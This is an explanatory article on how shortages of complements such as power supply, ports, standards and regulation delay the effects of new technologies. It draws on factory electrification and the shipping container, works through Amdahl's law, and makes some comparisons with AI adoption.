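# Infrastructure bottlenecks: why what a technology can do and what it changes are different things

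## Capability, complements and bottlenecks

An infrastructure bottleneck is a shortage of something people need before they can get much use from a new technology, such as electric power, a port, trained staff or a licence. Economists and historians of technology study these shortages because many inventions that later changed whole economies had very little effect for years, sometimes decades, after they first worked. The shortages also matter to forecasters, because knowing exactly what a machine can do is not enough to predict when it will change output, health or trade.

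The *capability* of a technology is what it can do under good conditions, which a demonstration, a trial or a benchmark (a standard test that gives each system a score) can show. An *effect* is a measurable change in the world that follows from use. For example, a car may be capable of 200 kilometres an hour on a test track, but its top speed has little effect on how soon commuters get to work when the road is full.

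### From a demonstration to a measurable effect

People often fail to distinguish four stages in a technology's development: someone demonstrates a capability, someone builds a product that works for ordinary users, people and firms adopt it, and measurable effects follow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path of artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. Their stages are "invention" (new methods), "innovation" (products that use those methods), "adoption" (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and "diffusion" (the wider social process through which use rises). In slides of the same title, Narayanan gives a different measure for each stage: benchmarks for capabilities, "uplift studies" (tests of how much a tool helps professionals in realistic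 work) for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the adaptation that comes last.

People can go wrong when they treat a result on one measure as a result on another. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam takers. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam tests recall of legal knowledge much more than skills that are hard to test by computer. There can be a similar gap between adoption and economic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), four economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, found that AI adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms. But most firms still used it lightly or not at all, and the effect on productivity across the economy looked small as of mid-2026.

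### Complements, and how use spreads

A *complement* is anything else a technology needs before it is useful. The car is the standard example. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) points out that cars need roads, filling stations and repair services as well as car factories.

Sometimes the complement is another invention that is poor at first. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg describes how patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first refused to patent the laser, arguing that light waves had never mattered to communications. Their refusal was reasonable, because the optical fibre of the early 1960s could not carry telephone calls, and without it the laser was of no particular use to a telephone company. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which went into service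 in 1988, carried 40,000 conversations at once, compared with 138 for the best transatlantic cable of 1966.

The *bottleneck* is the complement in shortest supply at a given time, so adding more of anything else helps little. A restaurant with six cooks and one oven gains little from a seventh cook but can serve many more meals with a second oven, until the dining room is full and tables become the bottleneck.

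*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology among users and the deepening of its use by each. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, use payment cards to separate the two. Card payments per head equal the share of people who have a card times the number of payments each cardholder makes. If everyone in a country has a card but rarely uses it, the technology has spread fully but card payments per head are still close to zero. Intensity of use can matter more than the number of users. According to one estimate they cite, differences in how intensively cotton mills used spindles and looms accounted for most of the gap in mill productivity between countries around 1910.

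The number of adopters usually follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Comin and Mestieri describe several mechanisms that produce this curve even when every complement is in place, so a slow start doesn't necessarily mean that something was missing. People may learn about the technology only from those who already use it, so few can spread the news at the beginning. Or firms may differ in what adoption costs and earns them, and those with the most to gain adopt first.

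The *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place. If a company invents a kind of phone and the first customer in another country uses one eight years later, the lag there is eight years. Fink and colleagues estimate that such lags have shortened a good deal since the first half of the twentieth century. But because the lag ends with the first user, it can be short even where hardly anybody uses the technology.

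A *general-purpose technology* is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is a familiar example because it powers lights, refrigerators and lifts, and people keep inventing new devices that use it, whereas a dishwasher only washes dishes. Carollo and colleagues judge that AI has all three features. Computers clearly do, and Rosenberg describes how airlines came to use them for wing design, automatic pilots, seat reservations and pilot training. Computers also choose routes that take advantage of high-altitude winds, which probably saved airlines well over $1 billion of fuel a year by the mid-1990s. But this use had to wait for weather satellites, a complement that arrived many years after the computer.

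*Total factor productivity* is output per unit of labour and capital combined. For industries, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2021), in *Expanding BLS Data on Total Factor Productivity*, also counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs. If a bakery doubles its ovens, bakers, flour and all other inputs and bakes twice as much bread, its total factor productivity stays the same. If it rearranges the room and bakes a tenth more bread from the same inputs, its total factor productivity rises by a tenth. Labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, would also rise if the bakery simply bought a better oven, so it is a less reliable guide to whether people have learned to do more with what they have. Timing can distort both measures. If the bakery spends a year installing machines before they bake anything, its inputs rise but its output doesn't, so its total factor productivity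 falls that year even if the machines turn out to be excellent.

### Four ways a complement can hold things back

Some complements take a fixed amount of time, however much is spent on them. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. More money can fund a larger trial or a second one in parallel. It may also fund research into an earlier sign of success, such as a blood test that predicts survival, but showing that the sign is reliable usually takes a trial.

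Other complements have limited capacity. A factory can make only so many units a month, and when demand exceeds that, buyers queue or bid up the price. Carollo and colleagues report sharp price rises of this sort for goods that data centres need, including memory chips. Money does help here, but only after a delay, because somebody has to build the next factory, and they will do so only if they expect the demand to last.

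A complement can also be a permission, such as a licence. Processing the application may take a few weeks of work, but the wait depends on rules, on how many applications the office can handle, and on whether anyone with authority wants to approve it. The wait can end in an afternoon or go on indefinitely. In a 2025 guide to their essay, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that users change their habits slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform is much less certain. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the problems caused by not modernising have become obvious.

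Somebody must also redesign existing plant and ways of working. A family that wants to replace a working gas cooker with an induction hob may need new wiring, pans and a worktop, so it makes sense to wait until the kitchen needs replacing anyway. Firms face the same choice with buildings that have decades of life left, and Rosenberg adds that reorganising work can proceed at a "glacial pace". New plants are therefore likely to adopt such a technology before old ones do.

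The four overlap in practice. A regulator may require a trial (permission plus fixed time), and only a few hospitals may be equipped to run it (capacity). Identifying which one binds still matters, because the remedies have little in common. For example, if a government pays for factories when the delay lies in a licence, the factories will sit idle.

### The arithmetic of a sequence

Suppose a process runs in sequence, each stage starting when the one before it ends. A share p of the total time goes to one stage, and a new tool makes that stage k times faster. Call the original total 1. The untouched stages still take 1 − p, and the improved stage now takes p/k, so the whole process runs

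1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times faster than before. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. The argument goes back to Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, a conference paper on the limits of gaining speed by adding processors to a computer. As k grows, p/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). No tool for that one stage, however good, can get past it.

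If a product takes 12 years from first sketch to first sale, and three of those years go to design, then p is one quarter. A tool that doubles the speed of design cuts the total to 10.5 years, and one that makes design ten times faster cuts it to 9.3. Instant design would still leave nine years, which is a speed-up of one third and saves less than four months compared with the tenfold tool. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives an example with an even smaller gain. If writing the design takes a fifth of a project, a tool that does it 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and the most any such tool could achieve is 1.25. The one-fifth share is an illustrative assumption, not a measurement from real chip projects.

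*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a version of the formula that covers several improvements at once. It divides each stage's share of the original time by that stage's speed-up, adds the results, and takes one over the sum to get the overall speed-up. Suppose the other nine years of the example go to trials, a factory and a licence.

| Years spent on | Originally | Instant design | Instant design, one-year trials |
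|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Trials | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Building a factory | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for a licence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 4 |

In the last column, building the factory is the longest stage, though it was originally a minor one. Cutting a year from construction would have saved a twelfth of the original total, but would now save a quarter of the time that remains. The bottleneck moves because each success makes the next obstacle a larger part of the problem, and so more worth removing.

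All of this concerns how long one product takes, but the number of new products each year depends only on the slowest stage. Suppose that every candidate succeeds, and that each year designers produce two candidates, the trial centres can test five and the factory can start making 20. Two new products then appear each year. If design becomes 25 times faster, 50 candidates arrive each year, but only five become products. After one year 45 candidates are waiting, and the last of them will wait nine years for its trial. If the trial centres expand to test 30 a year, the factory becomes the limit, at 20 new products a year.

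These calculations are easy to over-apply because they hold the amount of work fixed and assume the other stages don't change. *Between Spark and Silicon* also cautions that real workflows are not serial. If the firm in the table builds its factory during the trials, it risks wasting the factory but cuts the original 12 years to ten without speeding up any stage. Better designs may also fail fewer trials, so a design tool could shorten the trial stage without being used in it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to work with AI agents, notes that people can also use the extra speed to take on more routine problems in the same time, rather than to finish one problem sooner, which is known as Gustafson's law. Finally, the calculations treat every stage as indispensable. How well the lesson carries over from a single project to an economy depends on how far one input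 can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

### A hypothesis and two rivals

The hypothesis to test is that once someone has shown a capability, the arrival of the scarcest complement determines when the effects come. Infrastructure here means complements in the broad sense. Stated loosely, the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because every technology depends on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that many readers find their own thesis, a "long causal chain" between capability and impact, almost tautological. The claim is useful only if one can name the complement, say how long it delayed the effects, and show that they followed its arrival and did not precede it.

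A delay may also occur because the technology was not yet capable enough. Rosenberg observes that new technologies usually start out "in a very primitive condition". ENIAC, the first electronic digital computer, filled a room more than 100 feet long and broke down a lot because its 18,000 vacuum tubes all had to work at the same time. Forecasters who saw a small market for *that* machine were roughly right. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a more recent case, a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. More computers or better-trained nurses would not have fixed it, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis, information that nobody has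 at the time a prediction would help.

A technology may also work but not yet be worth its price. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew superbly, but by Rosenberg's account it cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. The older technology can also improve in the meantime. Between 1850 and 1880, just after iron steamships appeared, builders of wooden sailing ships cut the crew their ships needed by two thirds, which gave shipowners a decent reason to stay with sail. *Innovation and Diffusion* (Hall, 2004) adds that the choice is usually between adopting now and deciding later. Buyers cannot recover much of the money and time they put into switching, especially the time spent learning, so when the benefits are uncertain it can be better to wait, even if the technology looks worthwhile on average.

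There is good evidence for the rival explanations. In a 1957 study that Hall reviews, the economist Zvi Griliches asked why hybrid corn spread at such different speeds across the American Midwest. Expected profit and scale explained much of the variation. When each area started depended on how soon suppliers had bred seed that suited it. So late starts were largely due to capability, because suitable seed did not exist yet, and the speed afterwards depended largely on price and profit.

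The three explanations can be hard to tell apart. Complements cost money, so a missing one often shows up as a high price. Hall's example of wireless internet at home includes the base station, the technician and the hours the owner spends reconfiguring computers. The line between a technology and its complements can also depend on how the technology is described. Rosenberg reasonably attributes the weak prospects of early computers both to their primitive state and, a few pages later, to the lack of transistors, which he treats as a complementary invention.

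A workable test is to look at users who already had everything else they needed to benefit from the technology. If it failed even for them, it lacked the capability. If it worked and they still didn't buy it, the price was too high or the gain too small. The bottleneck explanation fits best when these users adopted the technology early and benefited, while otherwise similar users who lacked one identifiable thing did not, but caught up once they got it. Such clean comparisons are rare, and in some cases all three causes will have operated at different times.

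## Electric motors in factories, 1880s to 1920s

American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, but the great rise in factory productivity that historians connect with it came in the 1920s. Much of the interest in this delay comes from a later puzzle about computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a line that the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* sets beside the history of factory motors. Computers were spreading quickly through American firms while the growth of total factor productivity fell to historic lows, which economists call the productivity paradox. To explain this, the economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electricity, too, had spread for decades before it did much for productivity (a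 dynamo is an electric generator). Writers now extend the comparison to AI, for instance in fasterplease's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

### From one engine to a motor for every machine

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the change to electric motors from engineers' lectures and trade journals of the time. In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were working. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and fire could spread through the ceiling holes where belts ran between floors. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

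The first electric factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept nearly all the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The motor gave the mill a convenient way to use water power from a dam upriver, but the mill's layout did not change. Large plants with no cheap water power nearby were usually better off staying with steam.

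In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. The General Electric works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. A manager could now shut down one department and run another overtime, and a broken shaft stopped one shop instead of the whole building. Architects also had more freedom, because the shafts no longer had to line up with a central engine. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. Devine thinks the company would have been unlikely to choose this plan if belts had to carry the power around the corners.

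Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of the coal, but this was in itself a weak reason to switch. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a finished product, so the saving was worth less than 1 per cent of total cost.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers carried materials shorter distances. Cranes could travel overhead where belts had been in the way. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, so buildings could be lighter, and some had skylights. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. Machines also ran at steadier speeds without belts, which slipped under load. A firm could add a new wing without rehanging its shafts.

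In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The estimates came from people keen enough to present them at engineering meetings, so they probably describe the better cases. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works insisted that saving power had little to do with the switch to motors, and said he would have installed them even if they had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

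Engineers argued about unit drive for 30 years, partly because it required more motor capacity. A motor that drove a group of machines had to meet only the group's average load plus a margin, but a motor on a single machine had to meet that machine's peak load. The motors for unit drive often had five to seven times the total capacity of the one motor they replaced. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it was hard to say whether group drive or unit drive was better without knowing the details of the plant. Nobody collected national figures on the two systems, but Devine infers from textbooks, machine designs and the growth of power companies that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War.

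### What the national figures show

The table shows Devine's figures for the electric share of machine-driving capacity alongside the US manufacturing productivity growth that David and Wright (2003) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

| Period | Electric share of capacity, start to end | Total factor productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1889–1909 | under 1% to 25% | 0.7% |
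| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 0.2% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 5.3% |

At 5.3 per cent a year, the same labour and capital produce two thirds more after a decade, compared with 2 per cent more at 0.2 per cent a year. Electricity spread most between 1909 and 1919 (the middle row), yet productivity hardly rose. David and Wright acknowledge that the war complicates the comparison, because it may have held back investment in new plants and so left more catching up for the 1920s. Still, the figures are what one would expect if attaching a motor to an old shaft raised productivity little and redesigning the factory raised it a lot.

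The surge was also even across industries. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already had an exceptional decade. David and Wright use the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which raises everything together, and growth like mushrooms, which pop up in odd places. Growth in the 1920s was like yeast, so they look for a common cause. Electrification fits because output per unit of capital rose in nearly every industry after falling for years, and it rose more where electrification had gone further.

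The labour market also changed for every industry at the same time. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war and then new laws ended that, and after 1920 industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think electrification and the changes in labour reinforced each other, since an integrated electric plant needed reliable people and gave them more scope. How much each contributed is uncertain. Damron (2025) reports in *Gains from factory electrification* that studies dividing the period's growth among its causes, including David's 1990 article, assign between a quarter and a half of the manufacturing gain of the 1920s to electricity, which leaves at least half to other causes.

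### Old buildings, late power stations and slow learning

Part of the delay came from the poor quality of early motors, not from missing complements. Before 1885 they usually delivered less than one horsepower. The alternating-current motor, which was simpler and cheaper and did not spark, went on sale in 1892, but nobody could vary its speed without making it perform worse. That mattered less once manufacturers turned to specialised machine tools that ran within a narrow range of speeds. A bottleneck explanation therefore only has to account for the delay after the mid-1890s, not the whole 40 years.

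David's explanation, which he later developed with the economic historian Gavin Wright, begins with the factories that already existed. Suppose an old steam mill makes a roll of cloth for $90 in wages, cotton and coal, and its owner paid for the building long ago. A new electric mill makes the same roll for $80 but must also earn back $20 for the building and machines, for a total of $100, so the owner keeps the old mill. Somebody building a new mill should choose electricity, because a new steam mill would cost $110 a roll. Electricity then spreads only as fast as old mills wear out or demand requires new ones. Some owners waited a very long time. A shoe factory in Maine still turned its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.

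Many firms compromised by adding motors to their existing equipment, which brought some of the cost of electrification but little of the benefit. In David and Wright's account, the investment boom of the 1920s changed this by financing new plants that engineers could design around unit drive.

Power supply was the next obstacle. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 power companies supplied 57 per cent. The change mattered most to small manufacturers, many of whom could not afford a power plant and had rented shaft power along with their floor space. Alternating current had made long-distance transmission economical after 1895, and steam turbines later made large power stations much cheaper to build and run. David and Wright say the shift gained real momentum between 1914 and 1917, when electricity rates fell substantially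 relative to other prices. They also credit a political change, in which states largely replaced towns as the regulators of power companies, making it easier to raise money for regional networks.

Engineers and managers also had to work out how best to use the motor. Until the 1890s, Devine writes, most manufacturers saw electricity as a way to bring power *to* a factory, and few thought of using it to distribute power inside one. Machine tools also had to be redesigned. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their range for unit drive, but one engineer complained that there would be no lasting progress until the tools were completely redesigned. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend. Power companies found that they had to supply expertise as well as current. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and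 did the engineering and installation for free. Spending on this kind of redesign and engineering can lower measured productivity at first, an effect economists call a productivity J-curve.

If the bottleneck was a lack of cheap power, factories with cheap power should have gained early. But even those factories should have had to wait for the gains if redesign took a generation.

### Britain and Japan as tests

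Britain's power network came later. Kennedy and Delargy, in *The False Start*, found that the Lighting Act of 1882 held back investment in electricity, though it did not stop entrepreneurs who saw the possibilities. Small local companies then dominated supply for decades. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board only in 1926, and the board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933.

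Manufacturing productivity followed a similar timetable. David and Wright report that it grew by 0.6 per cent a year from 1873 to 1913 and by 1.9 per cent from 1924 to 1937, with faster growth after 1929 than before. By the end of the 1930s British factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. This was quick for a country full of old factories, which suggests that the supply of power determined much of the timing. Learning may still have mattered, because British firms could copy designs that Americans had spent 30 years working out.

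The British surge was also far smaller, at 1.9 per cent a year against 5.3 in the United States. Labour costs had risen at about the same pace in both countries between 1913 and 1924, so they alone don't explain the difference. David and Wright point to American high schools, whose graduates employers could easily train in new routines, while British apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. This is plausible, but Britain had also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s. With so many differences between the two countries, comparing them can't show which complement mattered most.

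In Japan, electric motors reached many workshops that had never had steam engines. Small weaving firms went straight from hand looms to electric ones, with no engine or shafting to write off, and by 1930 the country's switch to electric power was more complete than America's. By one set of estimates, manufacturing productivity there grew by 2.2 per cent a year from 1908 to 1920, 4.3 per cent in the 1920s and 2.2 per cent from 1930 to 1938, which would fit the American pattern. But an older set shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years on either side. David and Wright prefer the first set because it adjusts for working hours and for how fully firms used their equipment.

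### Gains by 1900, where there was power

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whole industries or countries, which can hide what happened in particular places. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) compiled figures from printed census tables for 142 industries in 134 urban areas of the United States between 1890 and 1940. They use the short reach of early power lines, which meant that factories within about 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant could buy cheap electricity and those farther away generally could not.

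The economists compare industries within each county, because a county with a big river may have prospered for reasons other than electricity. An industry that needed a lot of power, such as flour milling, had more to gain from cheap electricity than one that needed little. If electricity raised productivity, the gap between the two should have widened more near the hydroelectric plants than elsewhere. Anything that helped all industries in a county equally, or one industry equally in every county, does not affect this comparison.

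By 1900, proximity to hydropower had raised output per worker in power-intensive industries by about 4 per cent relative to industries with modest power needs. The difference reached about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before electricity could have caused one. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries across the whole country without regard to location, as earlier researchers had, the gain appeared only in 1930. The delay therefore looks longer when the average includes places without cheap power.

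They also found signs that factories near hydropower reorganised quickly. Capital per worker rose, the share of craftsmen fell, and from 1910 the affected industries employed people in a wider variety of occupations. From this they conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of electricity rather than the need to rearrange production. If they are right, David was about right on the length of the national delay but put too much weight on one of its causes.

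However, the finding for 1900 is weaker than the one for 1920. The main analysis uses a 1912 map to locate hydropower. When the economists used only the 44 stations that existed in 1900, the results became much noisier and the gains showed up by 1920. The size of the effect is also doubtful. Their estimates imply that 1 per cent more electric horsepower per unit of output raised output per worker by 1.5 per cent. That ratio can't hold in general, because the average industry's electric horsepower per worker rose about sevenfold between 1900 and 1910, while output per hour in manufacturing rose by only about 14 per cent. Output per worker can also rise just because each worker has more machinery.

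Damron avoids that last problem by using records of individual factories. He followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926. Mills that electrified raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent and their total factor productivity by about 9 per cent relative to mills that did not. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than extra machines and power. Electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts and did not make noticeably finer goods, so the most likely source of the gain is better arrangement of the work, though the records do not show floor plans.

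His comparison of full and partial electrification supports David's argument more directly. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills with none. Mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1 per cent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Because he compared different mills rather than the same mills before and after electrification, better management could account for some of the gap.

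Of 136 new mills that started up after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity. Three of those had bought an existing factory, and five were in towns with no electrified mill. The numbers are tiny, but they include both mills in inherited buildings and mills without a power line. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away.

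Energy was such a small part of a mill's costs that the price of electricity cannot have been the whole obstacle to electrification. If energy made up 3 per cent of costs, paying double for it would add 3 per cent to the total, and a 9 per cent rise in productivity would more than cover that. A mill beyond the power lines had to buy its own generating plant as well as motors and wiring, and that outlay probably deterred more owners than the running cost. Damron found that larger mills electrified sooner, as one would expect if the fixed cost was the main deterrent. A power line removed the need to buy a generating plant, but the mill still had its old building.

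The newer evidence supports a delay of roughly four decades between the first motors and the surge for American manufacturing as a whole, but not for every factory. Well-placed firms gained within a decade or two of having a good motor and cheap power. This is close to what the bottleneck hypothesis predicts. It fits less well with the idea that managers everywhere needed a generation to understand the technology.

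David and Wright addressed Solow's puzzle by calculating that computers had spread through the American economy by the late 1980s about as far as electricity had spread through its factories around 1900, so it was too early to be disappointed. They also noted that many personal computers served as terminals for old mainframes, much as early motors had turned old shafts. But they warned against using the electricity curve to predict when a computer boom would come, because the outcome depended on investments and policies that nobody had yet decided on.

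## The shipping container, 1956 to the 1980s

The shipping container is a cleaner case than the electric motor. Weak early motors explain part of the delay in factories, but the container worked well enough from the start, and nearly all the difficulty lay in the network around it. On 26 April 1956 a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto the *Ideal-X*, a converted wartime tanker. Five days later the ship reached Houston, where 58 trucks were waiting to haul them away. *The Box*, the economist Marc Levinson's history of the container, treats this voyage as the start of a revolution, although shippers had used metal cargo boxes for decades. The ship's owner, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean, saw earlier than most that ports, ships, cranes, trucks and trains would all have to change to suit the box.

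In 1956, loading loose cargo onto a medium-sized ship cost $5.83 a ton. McLean's experts put the figure for the *Ideal-X* at 15.8 cents, about one thirty-seventh as much. These figures, from Levinson as quoted in The Objective Standard, cover only loading, but customers paid for the whole journey. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites an estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, in France, before containers. Ports accounted for 49 per cent of the cost, the ocean voyage for 24 per cent and land transport for the rest. By Amdahl's law, even free ports would have cut the total by only about half, and both ports would have needed to handle containers.

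Nine years after the first voyage, containers were still a niche business. On the US West Coast they carried about 8 per cent of general cargo (packaged goods rather than oil, ore or grain). Hardly any containers crossed an ocean to another country until 1966, when services began between the United States and Europe.

### Cranes, berths and ships

The *Ideal-X* relied on cranes built for other work. The first crane designed for containers started up in January 1959 and could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes. That is 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times what a gang of dockworkers averaged.

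A container port also needed deep water and plenty of open ground for the boxes. New York City had piers from the 1870s and 1880s, some too narrow for a large truck to turn round. Large ports such as New York and London were reluctant to spend much on an unproven technology, so ship lines often went to minor ports and installed their own cranes. The traffic stayed in places like Newark, Oakland and Felixstowe. As with electric factories, it was easier to start afresh than to convert. German bombing had flattened Rotterdam's old port in 1940, so the Dutch could plan a new one on deeper water.

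Container ships sit lower in the water than older ships, so ports that were already deep cost less to convert. In *The local impact of containerization*, Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018) use differences in natural depth to separate the effect of a container port from the advantages of places likely to build one. They find that US counties near container ports grew an additional 70 per cent between 1950 and 2010, with most of the gains in counties that started with low population density and little manufacturing.

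Before containers, a ship often spent two thirds of its working time in port. Owners had little reason to buy fast, expensive ships until that time fell, especially when surplus wartime freighters cost as little as $300,000. For a ship that spends 20 days in port for every ten at sea, doubling its speed cuts the cycle from 30 days to 25 and allows only a fifth more voyages. If cranes reduce the time in port to two days, the same doubling cuts the cycle from 12 days to seven and allows 71 per cent more voyages. In Levinson's account, ships were the one crucial ingredient still missing at the start of 1965. Once ship lines began to order them, container capacity on the largest international routes grew quickly, rising about fourteenfold between 1968 and 1974.

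### Agreeing on a box

The early container lines chose different box sizes, each for sensible reasons. McLean's company, which later became Sea-Land, used 35-foot boxes because that was the longest a truck could legally pull on the roads to its home port. Matson, which carried tinned pineapple from Hawaii, used 24-foot boxes because a 35-foot box full of pineapple would have been too heavy for its cranes. Grace Line chose 17-foot boxes to suit the mountain roads of South America.

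Cranes lift a container by steel fittings at its corners, and these also differed between companies. McLean's company had applied for a patent on its design and threatened to sue anyone who copied it, so other firms had to develop their own. One company's cranes could not have lifted another's containers even if all the containers had been the same length.

The US government settled on container lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet in 1961 and gave construction subsidies only to container ships designed for them. According to Bernhofen and colleagues, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted these lengths in 1964, along with some smaller European sizes, and agreed on strength and lifting standards in 1965. The Federal Reserve economist Gisela Rua, in *Diffusion of Containerization* (2014), dates the international standard's approval to 1967.

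The standards had a limited effect at first. In 1965 only 16 per cent of the containers in service had a standard length. Sea-Land was still using 35-foot containers in 1967 to supply American forces in Vietnam. It ran the ships and many of the trucks, and the US military ran the port at Cam Ranh Bay. A company that controls both ends of a route doesn't need anyone else to agree on a container size. The commander of the US navy's sea transport service estimated that Sea-Land's seven container ships moved as much cargo as 20 conventional ones. This is close to a test of the bottleneck explanation, because the container worked quickly for users who already had the other things it depended on.

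Standards mattered more when one firm's container had to travel on another firm's ship, train or truck. They also let leasing companies buy containers that many carriers could rent, so an exporter or a small shipping line no longer had to own a fleet. The standards have since become hard to change. Levinson (2022) points out that North American roads now allow 53-foot containers but most ships are still suited to 40-foot ones, so some freight has to be moved from one container to another on its way inland.

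### Dockers and regulators

Dockworkers had good reason to fear the container, and they were well placed to stop it. In 1960, their union on the US West Coast accepted looser work rules in exchange for payments to its members. Starting in 1966, East Coast employers guaranteed enrolled dockworkers pay for at least 1,400 hours a year, whether or not there was work.

London had more trouble. The union banned its members from handling containers at Tilbury, a new terminal down the Thames. The ban lasted 27 months, until April 1970. Rotterdam spent $60 million on container berths in the meantime and took much of the traffic. London lost its position as a result, but Britain could still switch to containers because cargo could go through Felixstowe or Rotterdam. Bernhofen and colleagues calculate that the share of Britain's suitable cargo travelling in containers rose from 20 per cent in 1967 to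 about 80 per cent in 1973.

Regulation of freight rates lasted longer. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways, required a separate rate for each type of cargo. In 1931 it ruled that railways could not charge less for a container than for the same weight of the most expensive commodity inside. Suppose the rate is $1 per hundred pounds for tinned food and $3 for radios. A shipper who added one crate of radios to a container of tinned food would have to pay at least $3 per hundred pounds for the whole load, although hauling it would cost the railway about the same with or without the radios. The ruling made containers pointless on American railways. McLean's ships also needed the commission's approval, which took months of hearings.

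Some railways resisted containers even when no regulator made them do so. In 1967 the appliance maker Whirlpool asked the New York Central to carry containers of refrigerators from Indiana to the New Jersey docks. The railway advised it to send the refrigerators in ordinary boxcars and pack the containers at the port, so Whirlpool used trucks. European railways set up a joint company that same year to compete for container traffic. In the United States, cheap inland transport by rail came only after Congress loosened the rules in the late 1970s and in 1980. Railways could then sign long-term contracts and invest in cars that carried containers stacked two high, an idea McLean had tried to sell them in 1967.

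### Why one container port needs another

A port that installs container cranes gains little if the ports it trades with have none, because dockers at the other end must still unload by hand or turn the ship away. With *n* equipped ports, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs can trade containers.

| Equipped ports | Usable routes | Routes that one more port would add |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
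| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 |

If there are 20 ports and a route needs equipment at both ends, equipping half the ports opens less than a quarter of the routes. If a terminal costs as much as seven routes will earn, it would be a bad investment for the sixth port, which would open five routes, but a good one for the eleventh, which would open ten. Economists call this a *network effect*, meaning that joining becomes more valuable as more others join. It can leave every port waiting for the others even if all would gain by building at once. Shipping companies and ports had to build the container network almost from nothing, whereas mobile money in Kenya could use an existing network.

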